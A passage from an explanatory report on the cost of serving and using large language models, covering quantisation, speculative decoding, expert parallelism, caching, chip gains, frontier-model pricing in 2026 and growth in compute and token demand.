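Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes, so a single user gets about 96 tokens a second instead of 48. The smaller model also leaves 45 gigabytes for the cache, enough for 15 contracts.

| On one H100, at theoretical speeds | Tokens a second per user | Total tokens a second | Cost per million output tokens |
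|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, one user with a short text | 48 | 48 | $11.60 |
| 4-bit, one user with a short text | 96 | 96 | $5.80 |
| 8-bit, three contracts | 42 | 127 | $4.40 |
| 4-bit, fifteen contracts | 42 | 634 | $0.88 |

Halving the number of bits therefore raises the chip's output fivefold on contracts, without slowing anyone down. The benefit is smaller for a provider that already has enough memory for hundreds of users, because those users already share each read of the parameters. That provider needs faster arithmetic, which 4-bit storage alone doesn't provide. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that stores most of its parameters at 4 bits, but current chips multiply them no faster than 8-bit ones.

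Erdil also models larger systems, in which several chips share the work. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit parameters cuts the cost of Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second. Rounding the numbers can make the model less accurate, and developers limit the loss by simulating the rounding during training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports only a marginal loss from using a 4-bit attention cache, though DeepSeek kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to rounding.

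### Drafting several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check takes little longer than generating a single token, because the chip has to read the large model's parameters only once either way. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that the large model rejects, and the large model replaces the rejected token.

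The large model accepts each token with probability min(1, P ÷ Q), where P is the probability it would have given the token itself and Q is the probability the small model gave it. With a matching rule for choosing replacements, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had worked alone, so quality doesn't suffer. If the large model accepts each token with probability α, and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, the average number gained per pass is:

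V = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

Drafting five tokens at a time, with an 80% acceptance rate, yields about 3.4 tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that drafting with an 8-billion-parameter model doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, but raises the cost per token by 12%.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version on DeepSeek's live traffic. For the smaller of two models, each user received text 60–85% faster at the same total output. The baseline already drafted one token ahead, so the gain over ordinary decoding is probably larger. Predictable text is easier to draft. In a separate test, the large model accepted 77% of drafted tokens in mathematics but only 46% in casual chat.

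The gain shrinks when the system is busy, because checking tokens that the large model will reject takes capacity from other users. DeepSeek previously drafted only one token at a time because a fixed draft of three or five reduced total output under heavy load. DSpark instead checks about four to six tokens per request in moderate traffic and fewer as traffic grows.

### Mixture-of-experts on many chips

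DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design cuts arithmetic 18-fold, but it doesn't cut memory traffic by nearly as much, because different users' tokens need different experts. If the choice of experts is random, the share of them that the chips must read for a batch of b tokens is:

1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

Here s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 out of 256, so s is 32. One user needs 3% of the experts, 32 users together need 64%, and 100 users need 96%. With large batches, the chips do far less arithmetic than for an ordinary model of the same size but still read nearly the whole model. It takes about 5,400 users to keep the arithmetic units busy, by the same reasoning that gave 300 for an ordinary model. Ma and Patterson warn that mixture-of-experts designs make inference harder for this reason, and because they need more memory and more communication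 between chips.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, too many to fit on one H100. Providers place different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, a method called expert parallelism. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that doing this well takes several machines, each with multiple chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source system on 96 H100s that produced output for $0.20 per million tokens. The system generated up to five times as much text as the same chips would with the model divided among them in the usual way.

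Part of that gain came from running prefill and decode on separate machines. When the two phases share chips, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separating them avoids this delay and lets the provider choose a suitable batch size and number of chips for each phase, but the provider then has to send the attention cache from one machine to another. *SPAD* (2025) proposes designing different chips for the two phases. Data centres commonly separate the phases, but according to *HyPAIC* (2026), smaller systems often have to run both together.

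### Prompt caching and sparse attention

Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed, such as standard instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. With prompt caching, the provider saves the attention cache for that text and reuses it instead of repeating the prefill. Reusing an exact copy doesn't reduce quality, but it works only if the new request begins with the same text as the old one. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, 56% of the 608 billion input tokens that DeepSeek processed on one day in 2025 came from its cache. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million cached tokens and $0.55 per million for the rest.

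Caching is especially useful for agents, because they resend their growing history to the model with every call. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that providers have to send each conversation to the machine that holds its cache, or move the cache quickly between machines. DeepSeek keeps caches on disk for at least 72 hours, so the size of the caches affects its storage and networking costs as well as its chip costs.

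Sparse attention reduces this load by having the model use a small selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. A scoring step that takes little computation picks the tokens most likely to be relevant. With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per token as the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and needs 10% as much cache, even though it uses more parameters per token.

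DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by storing cache entries at 4 bits and sharing them between layers of the model. In half of the model, it also merges neighbouring tokens into one entry. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens take 0.9 gigabytes instead of 389. Most of the prompt also passes through only half of the model's layers, which nearly halves the computation needed for prefill.

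DeepSeek says that the new model performs better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. But it has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the compression reduces quality. Someone with an older model would have to retrain it to get these savings.

### What a day of DeepSeek's service cost

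DeepSeek's 2025 figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 machines. Each had eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the machines cost $87,072 for the day.

Each decode machine generated about 14,800 tokens a second, at a cost of $0.30 per million output tokens. Each prefill machine handled about 73,700 tokens a second, including those from the cache, at $0.06 per million input tokens. An output token therefore cost five times as much as an input token. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so each decode chip served nearly 90 users at once.

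DeepSeek would have made the headline 545% profit margin if every user had paid R1's full price. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the token counts include DeepSeek's website and app, which were free to use. The costs exclude staff and training. The figures are good evidence that serving the models was cheap, but not that DeepSeek made money.

Each decode chip in this well-designed system produced 1,850 tokens a second, which takes only about 7% of the chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity, not counting attention. The open-source serving project vLLM reports 2,200 tokens a second for DeepSeek models on an H200, a newer chip with faster memory.

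### Paying for speed

Serving fewer users at once makes each answer arrive faster but raises the cost per user. A provider can also speed up answers by spreading the model over more chips, which read different parts of it at the same time. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and beyond some point these exchanges add more time than the extra chips save.

Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, with speculative decoding and 8-bit parameters, can reach at most 189 tokens a second on 24 H100s. A cheaper system uses seven chips and gives each user 107 tokens a second for $0.27 per million tokens. Larger models are slower, with speed roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Faster memory helps less than in the single-chip example because it doesn't speed up communication between chips. For short texts, doubling memory bandwidth reduces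 the time per token by at most 20%.

A provider can lower its price per token by slowing its service, without becoming more efficient, so cost comparisons are meaningful only between services running at the same speed.

### Better chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year on average, but the growth has been very uneven. It was about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Among those chips, the GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much. Epoch AI measures performance as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling speed by halving precision doesn't count as an improvement.

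SemiAnalysis measures the cost of running actual models. Its *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* and the matching comparisons for the B300 and GB200 show much larger gains.

| Newer chip | Tokens a second per user | H100, cost per million tokens | Newer chip, cost per million tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 45 | $0.44 | $0.10 | 4.4-fold |
| B300 | 71 | $1.16 | $0.16 | 7-fold |
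| GB200 | 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7-fold |
| GB300 | 40 | $1.19 | $0.08 | 15-fold |
| GB300 | 70 | $4.20 | $0.18 | 23-fold |

H100 costs differ between comparisons because the settings vary and some comparisons count only output tokens while others also count input tokens. Within each comparison, the newer chip's advantage grows with speed, partly because an H100 system near its maximum speed can serve very few users at once, which makes its tokens extremely expensive. Cheng and colleagues found a 661% gain for DSpark under similar conditions but did not treat it as representative.

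The GB200 and GB300 systems in these tests link 72 chips closely, which suits expert parallelism. Blackwell chips can do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't. Some of the 15-fold gain therefore comes from methods that work better on the new hardware, and multiplying that gain by separate savings from quantisation and expert parallelism would count those savings twice. Epoch AI's 2.33 is the better figure for the gain from the chip alone.

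The newest system isn't always the cheapest. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the B300 at $1.41 per million tokens, the GB300 at $2.10 and the GB200 at $5.92. Software can also change how systems rank. With a program called TileRT, a single B200 server ran another model about three times as fast as a GB300 system with conventional software, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

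Energy use shows a similar gap between specifications and measured results. By NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 8-bit operation and a GB200 about 0.24, roughly a 1.5-fold improvement. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that NVIDIA, citing SemiAnalysis data, advertises up to 50 times as much output per megawatt for the GB300 as for the H100's generation. Keeping the arithmetic units busy saves far more energy than improving each operation, though "up to 50 times" is the most favourable case.

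Memory may limit future gains. Ma and Patterson report that NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. The fast memory that AI chips use also became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Decode is therefore unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as arithmetic.

### Which savings combine

Savings multiply when they reduce different factors of the same cost. Storing half as many cache entries, with half as many bits each, shrinks the cache to a quarter of its size. But each saving lowers the total bill only in proportion to the share it affects. Prefill made up about 42% of DeepSeek's costs on the day it described, so halving the cost of prefill would have reduced the total by about 21%.

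The savings from batching and speculative decoding overlap because both use the same idle arithmetic units. When memory isn't scarce, the savings from batching and quantising the parameters also overlap, because batching already lets many users share each read of the parameters. Prompt caching makes faster prefill less useful, since cached text needs hardly any prefill.

Several gains are also available only once. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model four times smaller, but another fourfold reduction would leave one bit per parameter. Raising the use of the arithmetic units from 7% to 100% gives a provider about 14 times as much computation from the same chips, which is the maximum. Better chips can keep adding to the savings, but at Epoch AI's average rate a tenfold gain takes almost six years. Existing methods alone can't sustain the rapid fall in serving costs.

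Quantisation and sparse attention work for a single user. Speculative decoding works especially well, because one user leaves the arithmetic units almost entirely idle. Batching and expert parallelism need many users at once, which gives large providers an advantage that new hardware could reduce a little. Ma and Patterson describe a type of flash memory that would hold about ten times as much as today's fast memory, with a similar read speed. A small system could then store a very large mixture-of-experts model. The attention cache would still need ordinary memory, because frequent writing wears flash out.

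Small users can also save money by batching if they are willing to wait. If the law firm rented an H100 all year to summarise its 20,000 contracts with the 70-billion-parameter model, it would pay $17,520, or 88 cents a contract. If it saved the contracts up and ran them 15 at a time with 4-bit parameters, the work would take about 12 hours a year and cost $24. A large provider can offer the low cost without the wait, because enough requests arrive at any moment to fill a batch. It still pays for chips that sit idle in quiet hours, but over the 24 hours DeepSeek used, on average, 82% as many machines as at its peak.

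## The cost of using the most capable models

Cheaper serving lowers the price of each token, but a buyer who always wants the best answer can still end up paying more. In the first section's example, the law firm paid 50 cents a contract for the leading model of 2026. Suppose that a year later the leading model's tokens cost half as much, but the firm now also has the model look up relevant cases, draft changes and check its drafts, which takes ten times as many tokens.

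| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per contract | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per contract | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Cost of 1,000 contracts | $500 | $2,500 |

The firm's bill rises fivefold. If it had kept to the 2026 task, it would have paid at most 25 cents a contract, and probably less with a smaller model.

### Where the extra tokens come from

A larger model costs more per token, whereas the other causes of a rising bill, such as longer reasoning on harder problems, increase the number of tokens. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of DeepSeek's distilled models on simple problems of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could typically add up to about 26 numbers, and the largest, with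 70 billion, about 364. Correct answers were longer for longer problems, but their length hardly depended on the size of the model. Each token, however, took 47 times as much arithmetic in the largest model as in the smallest.

The length of the reasoning also depends on the effort setting the buyer chooses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has five settings, which Artificial Analysis (2026) compared on its Intelligence Index, a combination of tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The model used 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

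Agents also use many input tokens because they resend their history with every call. Suppose an agent starts with the 8,000-token contract and makes 100 calls, each adding 500 tokens written by the model and 500 returned by a search tool. The agent produces 50,000 output tokens but uses 5.75 million input tokens, and doubling the number of calls would nearly quadruple the input. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows a similar imbalance in real tests, with 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens.

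Prompt caching keeps this affordable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, the agent's job would cost $48 without caching and about $4 with it, ignoring a small charge for saving the text to the cache.

Newer models also tend to take more steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 made about three times as many calls as its predecessor on tests of office work. On one of those tests, it made about six times as many calls at maximum effort as at low effort. Repeated attempts multiply the whole cost of a job. If a firm has an agent do the $4 job eight times and keeps the best result, it pays $32.

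### Three to eighteen times dearer a year

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running the best-performing model at each date between April 2024 and November 2025, on the same three tests they used for fixed-capability costs. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of a given score fell. The rise came from larger models that reasoned for longer, not from longer tasks, since the questions stayed the same.

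The trends are based on only the few models that set records during the period, seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests, so their direction is more certain than their rate.

Gundlach and colleagues also examined how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. They estimated the yearly rise in the logit of the score with and without holding the cost of running the test fixed. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the rise was 1.30 a year without holding cost fixed and 0.68 with cost fixed. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise after a year to 79% and 66%, respectively. About half of the measured progress was thus associated with higher spending. The share was about a fifth for fixing software and less for mathematics.

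The finding of "about half" describes the whole range of best-value models, cheap and expensive, and the mix shifted towards expensive ones over time. It doesn't mean that developers owe half of their record scores to higher spending. Among the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found a yearly rise of 1.00 whether or not they held cost fixed. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but release dates predicted their scores so closely that spending could explain almost nothing more.

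### The leading models of 2026

The cost of running the leading model on a fixed set of tests did not rise steadily in 2026. The table shows successive leaders on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort. The first three costs come from Artificial Analysis' comparison of 1 September. The fourth is an estimate from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which put Astra's cost per task at about 40% of Fable 5.1's.

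| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 62 | $3.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 63 | $2.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 66 | $3.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 September | Level with Fable 5.1 | About $1.50 |

In three months, the best score rose by four points and the cost of reaching it roughly halved. Three months is a short period, and much of the fall in cost came from one release by a competitor. Still, it shows that a 3-fold yearly rise is not inevitable.

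List prices were a poor guide to these changes. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Astra's price for cached text was higher, but it was cheaper per task because it used far fewer tokens. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of cached text by 75%, which saved about $1.40 per task, but the model generated 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more overall. In April, OpenAI had doubled the price per token with GPT-5.5, but running the index cost only 20% more because the model used about 40% fewer tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

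Effort settings also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertises a 40% lower running cost than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Token prices fell by only 20%, so the rest of the saving must have come from cheaper cached text and lower token use. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the saving holds at the default setting, but that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts the maximum-effort cost at $5.98 per task. Running the whole index took 260 million output tokens and cost $8,708.

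Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, now leads the index with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis reports that the model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second when it came out (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The $26.54 is not directly comparable with the $3.76 for Fable 5.1 ten weeks earlier, because the tests have changed. Artificial Analysis now gives Fable 5.1 a top score of 50 instead of 66, and even at low effort the model costs $4.47 per task, more than it cost at maximum effort in September. Its most expensive setting costs up to 2.9 times as much, or about $13. If Fable 5.2 took the same tests, it costs about twice that per task at maximum effort, even though its token prices are 20% lower.

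Using frontier models becomes more expensive partly because testers replace tasks that the best models can already do with longer and harder ones. Many users do the same.

### Ord's argument that the cost will last

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that these costs are a lasting consequence of how developers now improve their models. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who replied for Epoch AI in February 2026, sets out the argument, which has four premises:

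1. Reinforcement learning makes models better mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so a user has to pay for longer outputs to get the benefit.
2. Reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.
3. Reinforcement learning is approaching its limits, which leaves longer reasoning as the main way to turn more compute into more ability.
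4. A developer can spread the cost of training over every user, but inference costs money each time.

If all four are true, further progress adds a cost to every use, and progress from adding compute slows down.

The figure of 10,000 comes from two graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, showing how scores on a mathematics competition rise with compute. With 100 times as much inference, the score goes from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it goes from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Because the horizontal axes are logarithmic, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or four orders of magnitude instead of two. Ord finds similar results when comparing o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5. The ratio between the gains also stays close to one half when the scores are converted to logits,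 so it isn't an artefact of measuring in percentage points.

But the estimate is very sensitive to the slope, which is in the exponent. If a better training method doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, the 10,000 would fall to 100. Denain points to a study in which one method had a slope more than twice that of another, though at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the axes of its graphs, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Reinforcement learning was a small part of OpenAI's training costs at the time, so the company had little reason to use it efficiently.

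Denain largely accepts the first premise. Harder tasks often need more steps, and reinforcement learning doesn't seem to let a model fit many more steps into each token. Results from Laber and colleagues also support the premise. Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They found that progress in mathematics and software depended much less on higher spending than progress on science questions did. They suggest reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it can improve a model without directly raising the cost of running it.

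The main disagreement is over how long the cost stays high. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If it cost $50,000 for the first capable AI to copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at the faster rate the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. One cause is shorter reasoning, which Anthropic achieved between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Ord's study of costs covered only models that were the best available at release, so it couldn't measure this decline.

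Epoch AI's reply also lists reasons why the fall in costs might slow. Models below some size may not work well as agents, no matter how developers train them. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, which would mean that costs have fallen more slowly than measured.

Both positions could be correct, because Ord describes the cost of the newest abilities and Denain the later cost of old ones. To show that the burden lasts in Denain's sense, Ord would need evidence that a long task, such as a week of programming, still costs a lot years after a model first completes it. Denain would need to show that the cost of such tasks falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and that the cheap models are as reliable as the expensive ones they replace. Most of the existing evidence comes from short questions, and it is mixed. In competition mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues found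 that a 10-cent budget achieved about the same score as a $1 budget had three months earlier. But on GPQA Diamond, scores within a fixed budget levelled off.

### Cost compared with human labour

A $26 task is expensive if it replaces a web search but cheap if it replaces a day of a lawyer's time. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord used METR's results to argue that there is moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best models is growing exponentially. A later analysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion.

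One analysis divides the cost of running a model by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Each model's figure is the median ratio across the tasks it completed successfully that were close in length to its time horizon. This figure was about 3% for current leading models, and it showed no upward trend from one leading model to the next, although their time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

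When the same analysis limited spending on each task to one thirty-second of what a human would cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no limit. This suggests that progress did not depend on spending ever more per hour of human work, since the limit should then have slowed it considerably.

Ord's higher figures come largely from a different way of calculating hourly cost. Ord found the budget per task beyond which a model's time horizon grew little, then divided that budget by the time horizon. But a time horizon also depends on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those too. For GPT-5, the calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than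 $10. METR had also priced o3 and GPT-5 as if their tokens cost as much as those of o1, a particularly expensive model.

The later analysis has an acknowledged selection effect. Among tasks of the same length, models may succeed mostly at the ones that are cheap for them, so 3% could be well below the cost of typical work. Including failed attempts raises the ratio for o1 and o3, whose failures are also expensive. The selection effect changes the level of the ratio more than the trend, because every model succeeds about half the time at its own time horizon, which should make the selection about equally strong for each. Model costs also stayed below human costs at a stricter standard of 80% success.

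Even if the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays constant, the cost of each task can grow very quickly. If time horizons double every three months, the longest tasks a model can manage become 16 times as long in a year, and at 3% of the human cost, the price of each also rises 16-fold. That increase is within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, but theirs came from models costing more to run on the same questions, while this one comes from METR's models taking on longer tasks.

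Even a large rise in the ratio might not matter much to an employer. Suppose a person does a ten-hour job for $1,000. Each attempt by a model costs $30, half of the attempts succeed, and checking each one takes a person an hour, which costs $100. An acceptable result then costs (30 + 100) ÷ 0.5, or $260, by the formula from the section on fixed-capability costs. If each attempt by the model cost three times as much, the total would rise to $380, still far less than $1,000. The calculation is less favourable for work that takes nearly as long to check as to do.

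### Staying at the frontier or a year behind it

If the price of the best model triples each year while the price of any fixed level of ability falls tenfold, high prices are a temporary problem only for buyers who don't move to each new best model.

| Cost per task | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best model of the day | $1 | $3 | $9 | $27 |
| The previous year's best ability | | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
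| The best ability of year 0 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |

A buyer who needs only the capability available in year 0 soon pays almost nothing. One who always uses the best model pays 27 times as much in year 3 as in year 0, and benefits from the fall in fixed-capability costs only through what the new models can do. A buyer who stays a year behind pays one thirtieth of the frontier cost, but that bill also triples every year because the buyer keeps moving on to new capabilities.

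In 2026, the wait for a cheaper model of similar capability was often shorter than a year. About six weeks after Fable 5 came out, Claude Opus 5 slightly outscored it at a 25% lower cost per task. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort for a quarter of the cost. Three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and described it as being as good as Fable 5.1 on most work, with token prices 60% lower.

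Many buyers have little reason to keep upgrading to the most capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for long, complex or difficult tasks. A law firm that uses a model to write summaries can stop upgrading once the summaries are good enough. It has less choice in a lawsuit, because its arguments must compete with the other side's, and the other side may be using the newest model.

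## How fast the use of compute is growing

A buyer who keeps doing the same tasks needs less compute each year, while one who always wants the best answer may need more. Statistics on chips and traffic show the combined result, but they measure three different things. Installed capacity is the work the world's AI chips could do if they were always busy, and used capacity is the work they actually do. Demand at a given price is the work buyers would pay for if supply at that price were unlimited.

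Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, of which 900 are busy on average because the rest are broken or between jobs. At $2 an hour, customers would like to rent 1,500 chips. Use can't rise above 1,000, so the owner has to raise the price until enough customers drop out, or make some wait. The unmet demand wouldn't show up in a count of chips or a record of the work done.

### Chips sold and chips running

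Chip makers' accounts provide the firmest figures. Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because NVIDIA had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing power in a single quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

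Each year's sales add to total computing capacity, so the total can grow at a different rate from sales. If an industry starts with capacity equal to one year's sales, and sales then rise 6-fold in the first year and 2.5-fold in each later year, its total capacity grows 7-fold in the first year, then 3.1-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold. The real total has followed a similar path. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that it had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest yearly figure is 2.6-fold. Much of this slowdown is therefore due to the fading effect of the 2023 sales boom on the total's growth rate.

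Some of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take a quarter to start running after they are sold, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it was down to weeks. But chip makers may record a sale before the data centre's owner receives the chips, so the delay between sale and use may be longer than the installation time.

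Peak arithmetic speed also understates how much newer chips add. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic. Better memory and links therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which modelled one large open-weight model on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, had estimated that serving capacity grew 3.4-fold a year. All these figures describe what the chips could do, not how much they were used.

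### The largest training runs

Training runs are one measure of compute use, though each run is only a single job. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year, which compounds to about 10,000-fold since 2020. Developers achieved this by linking more chips together, running them for longer and buying better ones.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips. If the largest run grows 5-fold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of that capacity nearly doubles every year, which can't continue indefinitely. The share may already have stopped growing. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that a new model no longer needs a training run of record size.

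Data centres have kept growing nonetheless. The capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day. A training run of that size would use less than 1% of the site's yearly computing, so most of that computing must go to other work.

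### Research and serving at one developer

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The first section's comparison, in which a year of serving used about as much compute as training a model, left out all the experiments that lead up to the final training run. Research compute probably includes a lot of inference too, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers for grading.

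Anthropic's split may not be typical. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators and social media recommendation systems, among other things.

Spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Better chips let compute grow faster than spending. OpenAI reports that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a roughly fourfold rise each year.

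### Tokens processed

Google's token counts are the clearest public record of use. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. The count grew 6.7-fold in the second year, which implies about 49-fold growth in the first. Much of the volume probably comes from the summaries that Google places above its search results. Users don't pay for these summaries, and Google decides how often to show them, so the counts are weak evidence of demand at any particular price.

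Google's API traffic, which comes from other companies' software calling its models, is a closer measure of paid demand. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, a 4.6-fold rise. Dubach also reports that token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, has grown about 27-fold a year. That rate doesn't represent the whole market, because OpenRouter may be taking customers from other sellers.

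Epoch AI estimates that token demand is growing around 10-fold a year, about three times as fast as its estimate for capacity. It bases this on the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. But Google's counts for May 2025 and May 2026 show 6.7-fold growth, which is a smaller gap. The number of tokens processed also measures use, which can't exceed capacity. If that number grows faster than capacity for a whole year, either chips had been idle or the average token now takes less compute.

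To estimate demand more directly, Epoch AI calculated that software engineers who use AI daily would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. If all the world's Blackwell chips ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for requests the size of the law firm's contract, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens in. Demand could therefore exceed supply for requests with long inputs but not for short ones. The upper estimate of demand assumes that every engineer spends $300 a day, the maximum Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, so actual demand is probably well below it.

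### Why tokens are not a constant unit of work

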